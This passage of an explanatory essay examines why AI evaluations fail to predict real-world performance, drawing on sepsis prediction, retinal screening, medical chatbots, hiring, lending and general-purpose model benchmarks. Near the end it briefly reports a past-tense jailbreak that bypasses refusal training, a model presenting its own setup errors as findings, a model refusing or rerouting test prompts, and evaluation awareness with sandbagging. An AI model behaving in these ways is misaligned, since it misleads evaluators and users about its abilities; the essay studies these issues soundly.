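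| Scores before those criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did slightly worse than chance. Its precision was 5% in a population where 4.9% had sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave doctors almost no information. The model usually became good at spotting sepsis only after someone had begun to look for it.

When a doctor orders a lactate test, the model may legitimately use that order as a clue, because it is already in the record. Yang and colleagues distinguish this from data leakage, the familiar error of testing a model with information that did not yet exist when it would have had to make its prediction. But the clue is missing for the patients a hospital most wants help with, those who are getting worse without anyone noticing. Such clues can be very informative. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in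 which models that used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no vital signs, laboratory results or notes, came close to published results for models that used the full record.

The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is not an exact measure of how much the model relied on doctors. Looking earlier in a patient's stay also means using less data, and Yang and colleagues warn that discarding scores changes the mix of patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* quotes an Epic spokesperson who said that several organisations had studied the same model in hospitals with other workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. The drop and the benefits could both be real, because a late alert may still prompt a doctor who has ordered a test and moved on to another patient to act sooner.

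Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had first trained it locally. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it performed better than the original in all four systems. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. The revision seems to have fixed much of the problem.

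Results elsewhere were more mixed. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts without showing its scores to clinicians. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall and did not change when they counted only scores from before an order for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

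The figure also depended on how the researchers defined sepsis. It was 0.89 under a definition common in clinical research, 0.94 under one that American hospitals use to report quality of care, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The number of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. If a hospital compares two vendors' scores without checking their definitions, the difference may come from the definitions rather than the systems.

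Even with the improved version, a buyer could not simply copy another hospital's settings. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold score of 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another. At those settings, precision ranged from 13% to 26%.

### The clinic around the system

A test may include the right patients but not the conditions in which staff have to use the system. Google developed a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In earlier tests, its sensitivity and specificity both exceeded 90%. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then watched and interviewed nurses who used it in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

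To avoid mistakes, the program rejected photographs whose quality was too low to grade. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Some photographs were poor because many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly. Patients whose photographs were rejected were supposed to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a long journey and time off work for someone with healthy eyes. Where the internet connection was weak, uploads were slow and the queue grew. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because it might cause them trouble.

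The earlier tests had measured how well the program graded usable images, but the clinics needed it to screen every patient. It could therefore do worse there even if it did not misread the photographs it accepted. If a program finds 90% of the disease in the images it accepts and rejects 21% of images at random, it finds only 71% of the disease by itself. Finding the disease in the rejected images depends on whether those patients make the journey. DERM, which could not analyse about one lesion in six, has a similar weakness.

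*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports on a later study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand, where retina specialists checked the program's work. For sight-threatening disease, the program's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and their specificity was almost the same. The technology could therefore work in Thai clinics, but the earlier fieldwork had found obstacles that further testing on stored photographs could not have revealed.

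Epic's sepsis model depends on workflow in a less visible way. In the first hour after a patient arrives, its scores are unreliable until the laboratory returns a blood count, and Epic recommends ignoring them until then. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis before the blood count came back. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at one site and 30.1% at another. The published AUROC does not cover them, and a hospital with a slow laboratory will have more of them.

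Muting alerts can also make a model perform worse. Because most alerts are false, many hospitals let doctors mute them for some hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend some form of silencing to reduce the burden. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the effect. They first checked each hour's score to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor experiences than taking each patient's highest score. That alone lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62 and the precision from 14.5% to about 4%. When they also muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, even though the model's calculations had not changed. An early false alarm could silence a later alert that came just as the patient was developing sepsis. Muting may still be worthwhile if doctors would otherwise ignore every alert, but a hospital should test the model with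 the mute setting it intends to use.

Using a system can even change the answers people measure it against. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it helps create the diagnosis that makes it look correct. They acknowledge this, but point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived, which is some evidence that the effect was small.

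### The person asking the questions

How well a general-purpose language model works depends heavily on its user, who decides what to type and what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

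When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

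In conversation with real people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their scores when tested alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out something important. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and many users then failed to pick out a correct one. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

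Two kinds of test without human participants would not have predicted this. The researchers gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions from medical exams on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while its users scored under 20% on the scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than the human participants did, and the scenarios on which they did badly were not reliably the ones on which people did badly. A simulated patient is likely to describe its symptoms clearly and in full, which many human participants failed to do.

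The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so its models are more than two years old and far less capable than today's. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether the people using them will benefit. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone who is really in pain might describe it better, or might panic.

A more recent study had encouraging results, but it measured something else. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors at one hospital watched every conversation and never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set beforehand, though they had to correct or supplement up to six. By the rule of three, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The study also had no comparison group without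 the chatbot, so it cannot show that the chatbot helped patients do better. Still, a chatbot that takes a history asks the patient for what it needs, as a doctor would, which might prevent some of the omissions that Bean and colleagues saw. According to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences will test a similar idea by comparing a structured interface with an ordinary one, to find out whether better design can help people share their symptoms and interpret the advice.

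### Why test results cannot establish their own relevance

Suppose a hospital installs the mole classifier and wants to know whether it works as well there as in the developer's test. It runs the classifier on 1,000 local lesions, of which 200 are malignant, although nobody at the hospital knows that yet. The classifier labels 270 of them malignant, exactly the share that the developer's results would predict. Two very different situations could produce that number:

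| Out of 1,000 local lesions | As good as in the test | Much worse than in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 190 | 110 |
| False alarms | 80 | 160 |
| Labelled malignant in total | 270 | 270 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 90 |

The hospital cannot tell these two situations apart from the labels, however many photographs it runs. A larger test by the developer would not help either, because it would only measure performance on the developer's cases more precisely. The hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for some of its own patients' lesions. It would not need many to rule out a failure this bad, because among 20 confirmed cancers, the classifier would find about 19 in one situation and about 11 in the other.

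Without local diagnoses, the hospital has to assume that something stays the same between the two places, for example that cancers look the same everywhere and only their frequency differs. Under that assumption, it can calculate its own base rate from the share of lesions that the classifier labels malignant. If that share is 11.7%, the base rate must be (0.117 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 2%, as in the pharmacy. But the same method would give 20% for both columns of the table, so it would not reveal that one is worse. The study of darker skin shows how the assumption can fail, because the classifiers responded differently to the same disease on different patients.

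We could also assume that the same record means the same thing in both places, even if some kinds of patient are more common in one. That assumption is wrong when staff habits differ. For example, a lactate order is a strong sign of sepsis in a hospital where doctors order the test only when they are worried, but a weak sign in one where nurses order it for everybody.

Statistical checks can sometimes reveal that an assumption is false. If the local photographs are much darker than those in the test set, the hospital has good reason to worry. Finding no visible difference is weaker evidence, because the difference that matters may be in the diagnoses, which nobody has collected. Some language models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

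External validation helps. A system that has worked in ten varied hospitals is more likely to work in an eleventh than one that has worked in a single hospital, though it may still fail there. Yang and colleagues argue that external validation can leave open the decisive question of whether the information the system used to score well exists when people most need help. If doctors at the new hospital order tests in the same way as doctors at the old one, a model that relies on those orders will pass there too, but it will still fail patients whose condition nobody has noticed.

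### Describing the place of use before testing

If a test's relevance depends on where and how people will use the system, somebody has to describe that use before choosing the test. Yang and colleagues propose that developers of medical models state which patients the model is for, at what stage of care it will be used, what it predicts and how far ahead. The developers should then trace where each important input comes from and ask whether it would exist at that stage. A model meant to warn doctors before they suspect a problem should be tested only on records made before doctors suspected one.

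Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) offer a more general procedure in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*. An organisation interviews the people who will use the system, answer for it or live with its effects, and turns their concerns into things that somebody could observe. The resulting "Context Brief" records the workflow, the decisions that depend on the evaluation, and how the system might affect people. It also separates questions that testers can answer using only the system's outputs from those that require watching people use the system.

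They illustrate this with a railway company that wants software to rank job applicants and a chatbot to answer staff questions about them. An ordinary test would check whether the ranking picks out good candidates, but not how staff use it. Busy staff may read only the applications at the top of the list, so the order could decide who gets a job even if everyone agrees that it is only advice. Managers might also want to know things that a test of the ranking alone would not show, such as whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, and whether front-line staff would be blamed for its mistakes.

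The procedure is sensible, but Holmes and colleagues only illustrate it. They do not show that it helps organisations predict how well their systems will perform. It also depends on people knowing what is special about their workplace. The Thai nurses could have told a visitor that their rooms were bright and their internet was slow, but few doctors could have listed the ways their suspicions affect the patient record.

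Bellibatlu and colleagues take a more mechanical approach with RISED, a framework for provoking failures before a system reaches its users. It checks, for example, whether a model gives the same answer when the same medical facts are recorded in a different format, and how many decisions flip when someone moves the alert threshold. In the worst threshold result, as many as 64.2% of decisions flipped. The data came from an American health survey whose latest edition had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol. Checks like these can show that a system is fragile, and a hospital can run them on old data in an afternoon. But they work only for changes that somebody has thought of, so they depend as much as any other test on a description of where the system will be used.

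Such a description can be short. A hospital considering Epic's first sepsis model could have written, "We want warnings about patients who no doctor yet suspects have sepsis." It would then have known to ask how accurate the model's warnings were before doctors acted, and would have had grounds to refuse the model if nobody could provide those results.

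## What if success cannot be defined or checked?

A hospital can test its mole classifier by sending lesions to a pathologist, who will say which labels were right. An airport whose cameras label some passengers "suspicious" has no comparable way to check those labels. Guards may disagree about a passenger, and a search may turn up nothing, but neither shows whether the passenger was suspicious. Robbins (2025) argues in *What machines shouldn't do* that nobody can say how effective a machine is at such evaluations, so people should not delegate them to machines.

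This claim goes further than the one Robbins made in 2019. A hospital may start using a classifier once somebody has tested it and found it good, but if Robbins is right about evaluations, no test could make the airport's system acceptable. Robbins has other objections to machines that evaluate, such as their lack of moral agency, but those would apply even if somebody could measure a success rate.

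### Loitering or suspicious?

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, sorts the outputs of an image classifier into three types:

- Descriptive outputs report what is in the picture, such as "man", "black bag" or "inside".
- Thick evaluative outputs describe and judge at once, such as "suspicious" or "dangerous".
- Thin evaluative outputs only judge, such as "bad".

A guard who calls someone suspicious might mean that the person is alone, wearing a ski mask, loitering and biting their fingernails. The guard also implies that there is something bad about this. Robbins would let the machine report "loitering" and "solitary" but have a human decide whether the person is suspicious.

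In 2021 Robbins told Delta, a magazine at Delft University of Technology, that loitering could mean the same person has wandered around a two-metre area for more than two minutes. Anyone with the footage and a clock can check whether the system applied that definition correctly, but no such procedure exists for the label "suspicious".

The same problem affects software that picks "good" job candidates. Robbins (2025) points out in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that hiring committees argue about what should count in a candidate's favour. Some academics think a researcher's h-index, which reflects how often others cite their papers, predicts future performance, while others would rather read a sample of their writing. Two committees can reasonably choose different people, so neither committee's choices can serve as the correct answers for testing the software.

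But whether someone is "suspicious" is only partly a matter of opinion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, the philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "thick concepts", held that both the world and people's values guide the use of such concepts. A guard who calls a sleeping toddler suspicious has made a mistake. A tester could therefore collect clear cases. Suppose reasonable guards agree about 600 of 1,000 passengers, and the system matches them on 540. It is right in 90% of the clear cases. Its overall rate is between 54% and 94%, depending on how the tester counts the other 400, if those have right answers at all. This test can identify a system that fails on the clear cases, but an airport mostly wants help with the unclear ones.

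Philosophers disagree about whether the unclear cases have right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that philosophers have looked to such concepts to help decide whether ethical claims can be objective. Robbins's argument relies only on a weaker premise, that nobody has a way of finding the answers that reasonable people would accept.

Descriptive terms can be disputed too. Sepsis has several definitions, so testers choose one and report the success rate for it. An airport could likewise define "suspicious" as loitering for two minutes, but guards who receive the alert will probably still understand the word in its ordinary sense and treat the passenger accordingly. Calling the alert "loitering" avoids this. Somebody still has to judge that two minutes is too long, but passengers can see that rule and object to it.

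"Terrorist" is harder to define. Yee (2024), in *Construct Validity in Automated Counter-Terrorism Analysis*, cites a review of more than 100 definitions that found at most one common element, the production of violence. American authorities have arrested people as terrorists for intending to give medical aid to al-Qaeda members, and a 2014 Saudi law counted anyone who called for atheist thought as a terrorist. A classifier might therefore do well under one government's definition and badly under another's. Yee concludes that governments should use machine learning at most to identify particular individuals whom they already consider terrorists, and not to look for possible terrorists in a wider population. There is a correct answer to whether a face belongs to a named person, regardless of whether the government has good reasons for seeking that person.

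### Answers that exist but are hard to get

Sometimes a right answer exists, but the tester cannot easily obtain it. Time, money or a better test may solve this practical problem, so it does not support a permanent ban.

One such problem is that there may be too few cases to test on. The 100,000 terrorists in Robbins's estimate are about 0.0014% of 7 billion people, or one in 70,000. (The 2021 thesis gives 0.000014%, a hundred times too low.) A tester who picked people at random would have to examine about 14 million of them to include 200 terrorists. Attackers who act alone are rarer still. If a country had records of only 20, and a system recognised 18 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. Countries could pool their records, but this would help only if attackers in different places left similar traces.

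Unlike melanomas, the people a system is looking for may change their behaviour to avoid it. Terrorists who learn that the authorities are monitoring mobile phones switch to disposable prepaid ones or trade SIM cards. Robbins gives the example of American extremists who used the phrase "big luau" as code for killing police officers. A filter that flagged the phrase would also catch Hawaiians inviting their families to a pig roast, and the extremists could choose another code. A sensitivity measured in March may be wrong by June, partly because people have changed their behaviour in response to the system's success. Testers can use recent cases, repeat the test often and pay people to try to evade the system, but they will always be somewhat behind.

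A lender has a different problem, because it sees the outcome only for the applicants it accepts. Suppose software approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of them repay. The lender can truthfully say that 95% of its approvals were right. It never learns what the other 400 would have done, and two very different situations would look the same to it:

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Most refusals were right | Most refusals were wrong |
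|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 570 | 570 |
| Approved and defaulted | 30 | 30 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 300 | 60 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 100 | 340 |
| Share of all decisions that were right | 87% | 63% |

The lender could find out by lending to a random 40 of the 400 people it would otherwise refuse. About 10 would repay in the first situation and about 34 in the second. The first would mean about 30 bad loans, which a large lender might accept to get the information. Records from rival lenders would cost less, but they cover only people those lenders thought safe. A parole board also doesn't know how the people it refuses would have behaved, but it could hardly release prisoners at random to find out.

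Acting on a warning can also make it impossible to check whether it was correct. Robbins imagines an algorithm that searches social media for people at risk of becoming radicalised. If the police visit someone it flags and that person never turns violent, either the visit prevented violence or the warning was false.

### Does agreement with experts count as success?

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will want a number to advertise. It could ask experienced recruiters to rate the same applicants, then report how often the software agreed with them.

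Some of the agreement between the software and a recruiter would be due to chance. If each calls 20% of applicants good, and they choose them independently at random, both will say "good" for 4% and "not good" for 64%, so they will agree about 68% of the time. An advertised agreement of 80% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

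Even perfect agreement would not show that the recruiters were right. Amazon abandoned a recruiting algorithm that had learned from the company's past hiring to prefer men. The managers who made those hiring decisions might well have agreed with it. Experts can also give a system a low rating because it is better than they are. When AlphaGo played its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, people thought the move was strange or bad until the rest of the game proved them wrong. The experts could discover their mistake because Go has a winner, but a hiring committee has no comparable way to discover its own.

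Agreement with a person is a proper measure of success when a system is meant to copy that person's judgement. A publisher might want software that sorts manuscripts as its chief editor would, and it could measure how often the two agree as easily as a hospital checks mole labels. The result would not show whether the editor has good taste. *Work Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that carry out professional tasks, recommends reporting agreement with a person separately from the quality of the work, because a system that copies someone faithfully can also copy their mistakes.

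Developers increasingly use another AI model as the grader, since experts are slow and expensive. They then need to measure the grader's own success rate. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares model graders with human annotators. The annotators judge one requirement at a time, deciding whether there is sufficient evidence that the work meets it. They cannot give credit just because something appears reasonable. Two groups label the items independently, and the benchmark uses adjudicated labels.

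Narrow questions like these leave less room for disagreement, and anyone could check the answers to many of them. But somebody still has to choose the requirements. As *Work Agents* notes, a report can contain correct numbers and fail to inform the decision it was meant to support. A grader with a perfect score on the benchmark would have shown a useful skill, but that skill is still agreement with the annotators about how to apply the requirements.

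*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) warns that machine graders whose errors are correlated may provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. By the formula for effective sample size, ten graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent graders. A developer would learn more by adding one grader that uses a different method or different evidence than by adding more of the same kind.

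### Can job performance settle the matter?

An employer could instead wait to see how the people it hired turned out. Robbins replies that a terrible candidate might happen to do very well in the job, and that there may have been a better candidate whom the employer didn't hire.

Both replies are correct about a single hire, but neither shows that success is unknowable. Luck matters much less over several hundred hires, for the same reason that it matters less over several hundred moles. An employer doesn't see how rejected candidates would have performed, just as a lender doesn't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but a large employer could investigate this by hiring a few low-ranked applicants at random. It could then learn whether high-ranked applicants usually do better than low-ranked ones, though not who was the best candidate for any one job.

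Defining "do better" is harder. Sales figures are facts, but they may not show other things a good salesperson does, such as training new colleagues or refusing to mislead customers. If the employer uses managers' ratings, it is again measuring agreement, possibly with the same managers who made the hiring decisions. It could also count being hired as success, but Robbins (2023) calls this circular in *Recommending Ourselves to Death*. The software is meant to find good candidates, and anyone the company hires would then count as good. Robbins compares this kind of substitute to judging a food recommendation by whether the customer ordered the French fries.

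An employer can avoid this circularity by claiming only what it has measured. For example, "Four in five of the people this software recommended were still here after two years" gives a success rate for a stated function. Job applicants and managers can then argue about whether keeping people for two years is the right goal for the company.

### Do human evaluators meet this standard?

A hiring committee has no success rate either. If it is wrong to rely on an evaluator when nobody can know how well it works, companies should stop using committees as well as software, and they would have to hire at random.

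Robbins can answer that people judge a committee differently, by its criteria, its members and the reasons it gives, which it can defend when challenged. An opaque algorithm gives people no reasons to challenge. Some tools generate explanations for such algorithms, but Robbins compares these explanations to a translation from German for someone who knows no German and so cannot tell whether it is accurate.

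This is a reasonable defence of committees, but it means that the argument from efficacy cannot justify treating people and machines differently without the demand for reasons. That demand counts only against opaque machines. A program that approves a loan if the applicant earns more than €5,000 a month can output the reason for its decision, and that reason is certain to be the real one. Members of a committee, by contrast, might sincerely say that a candidate lacked experience when they were really put off by an accent.

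*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) describes a "Better Decision Argument", which holds that people have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. For loans, a random sample of applicants could help show which decisions were better. For job candidates, the two sides would first have to agree on what makes one decision better than another, which is what hiring committees argue about.

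Some tests can expose bad evaluators without settling what makes a good candidate. An employer could give its software 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for a man's name on one and a woman's on the other. If the verdicts differ in 80 pairs, at least 80 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong, whatever a good candidate is. The employer could also test its recruiters by giving each of them one version at random and comparing how often the men and the women succeed. Software that rejected everybody would pass, so consistency cannot prove that an evaluator is good. But Robbins's claim that nobody can evaluate such systems for efficacy is too strong, because a tester can put an upper limit on how often they are right. If a system does badly on clear cases or matched pairs, the employer has enough reason to stop using it.

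### Europe's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU introduced the ban partly because of doubts about whether the technology works.

"Angry" is a factual output, unlike evaluative ones such as "suspicious" or "good candidate", but it is hard to check. A tester can ask people how they feel, but they may lie or not know, and an employee has good reason not to admit to being angry with the boss. Robbins quotes the recruitment company HireVue, which nonetheless claimed in 2019 that its video interviews could measure a candidate's empathy. Robbins also cites research that found no sound basis for reading emotions from facial expressions, and a study in which emotion-recognition software assigned negative emotions more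 often to people of colour.

Recital 44 of the Act, which gives the reasons for the ban, lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among the technology's key shortcomings. A reliable system would give the same answer whenever the same emotion occurred. A specific one would not mistake concentration for anger, even though both can produce a frown. One that generalised would work across cultures and situations, but according to the recital, people express emotions differently even from one occasion to another.

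These doubts apply to the whole method, so lawmakers did not have to wait for a success rate for every product. If faces are a poor guide to feelings, more training photographs will not fix the problem. Raji and colleagues made a similar argument about inferring criminality from a face. But the doubts came from research, and later research could overturn them, so the ban is not an example of Robbins's stronger claim that some outputs are impossible to test.

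Doubts about whether the technology works do not fully explain the ban. The Act lets a therapist use emotion recognition for medical reasons, although faces are no easier to read in a clinic than in an office. The recital also cites the technology's intrusiveness and the power employers and schools have over the people they would be watching. Both objections would apply even if the technology worked. Accurate software could do workers more harm than software that guessed, because it could show an employer exactly which of them resented their manager.

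## Can the success rate of a general-purpose model be known before release?

People can check much of what a general-purpose language model does, whereas nobody can check whether a passenger really is "suspicious". Somebody can run a program the model has repaired, and a lawyer can compare its summary of a contract with the original. But the same model does thousands of different tasks, so it has no single function and no single success rate.

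Imagine two models that summarise documents and answer tax questions:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that are correct | 95% | 85% |
| Tax answers that are correct | 40% | 60% |
| Overall rate in an office where 90% of requests are for summaries | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| Overall rate in an office where 90% of requests are about tax | 45.5% | 62.5% |

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, might contain equal numbers of each kind. X would score 67.5% on it and Y would score 72.5%. Neither office would get those success rates in its own work, and the office that wants summaries would choose the wrong model if it relied on the scores.

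Which of two real models scores higher can also depend on the kind of task. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

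Robbins accepted in 2019 that requiring people to know a machine's function, inputs and outputs would rule out general AI, because "general is the opposite of precise". This seemed a small loss, since Robbins wrote that a machine able to outperform people at almost any task was "not even on the horizon", and compared discussing its ethics to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat.

That forecast now looks wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The model is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks.

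Robbins's requirement excludes any machine without a precise function, so it does not depend on whether these models deserve that name. Robbins had already complained in 2019 about one such machine, the Amazon Echo home assistant, which Amazon sold with the slogan "just ask". Applied strictly, the requirement would rule out the way hundreds of millions of people now use AI. A more workable version would require a known success rate on each task that anyone relies on the model to do. Developers would then need tests that predict how well a model will do those tasks after release.

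### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world, and give three reasons for it.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model may find the right option by a shortcut that would not help it answer the same question without options. Testing for the most dangerous abilities also raises an ethical problem, since checking whether a model can help develop a weapon may mean asking it to do so.

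Even a sound benchmark may not predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. A developer who looked only at the scores would have seen no reason not to release the warmer models.

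Testers also cannot foresee every way a model might fail, because people use it for so many things. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers found that putting a request in the past tense was sometimes enough to get an answer. Testers can easily add a known trick like this to a test, but the test will still miss tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

Better questions could fix poor benchmarks, but a tester would still have to know what people will ask and what they will do with the reply, which made a large difference in the British experiment with medical scenarios.

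### Grading finished work

Testers can narrow the gap by replacing exam questions with work that somebody needs. Epoch AI did this with its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements.

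In November, Epoch published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied at the top of its benchmark index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A manager at Epoch who had relied on the index would have treated the two as interchangeable.

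None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 can therefore score 82% and still have a success rate of zero, if success means work that Epoch would accept without changes. The requirements a model misses can also be the most important ones. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their word limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, so a reader who trusted the report would have been worse off than one who had no report.

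Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmarks give a more favourable picture. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, as schools coach pupils for an exam. But Epoch's results cover only a few kinds of task at one research organisation, so a law firm or an architect might find that GPT-6.2 Astra is the better of the two.

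The Remote Labor Index, developed by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, covers more kinds of work and counts only finished projects. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), it contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count the project as a success only if the AI's version is at least as good.

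In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects at that standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3%. If that score covers all 240 projects, it represents about 99 successes, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 48%. Chance therefore cannot explain the rise, and a buyer who relied on the October 2025 figure would have badly underestimated the newest model.

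Each of these rates depends on the set-up as well as the model. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Most models could spend $50 on a project, and Fable 5 could spend $150. Some of the improvement since October 2025 probably came from this stronger set-up. Robbins similarly argued that people should evaluate a driverless car as a whole, because passengers experience its turns and braking, not the output of each algorithm inside it. Fable 5's rate of 15.8% is therefore not a good estimate for a company that gives it ten minutes and no critic.

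Testers may not know which model they have tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The organisations' scores fairly measured what a customer making the same requests would have received, but not Fable 5 itself.

Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until the success rates it gave older models matched those from human judges. But it passed far too many projects by newer models: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where human judges had passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where they had passed 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A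 judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice. The newer systems could produce work that looked finished, which the older ones used for calibration could seldom do.

A model's success rate on one kind of job is weak evidence about its success rate on another, even if the other seems easier. In software engineering, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern across its freelance projects. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they could not transcribe music that a skilled professional would write down quickly.

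The projects are also more clear-cut than most jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that they are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean a model could do a freelancer's whole job. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants.

### When a model recognises a test

A language model can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, so it may behave differently in the two. A mole classifier doesn't have this problem, because it treats a photograph the same way whether a tester or a doctor supplies it. During a test, a language model might follow rules more carefully than usual. It might also perform worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues note that models have done this in some experiments.

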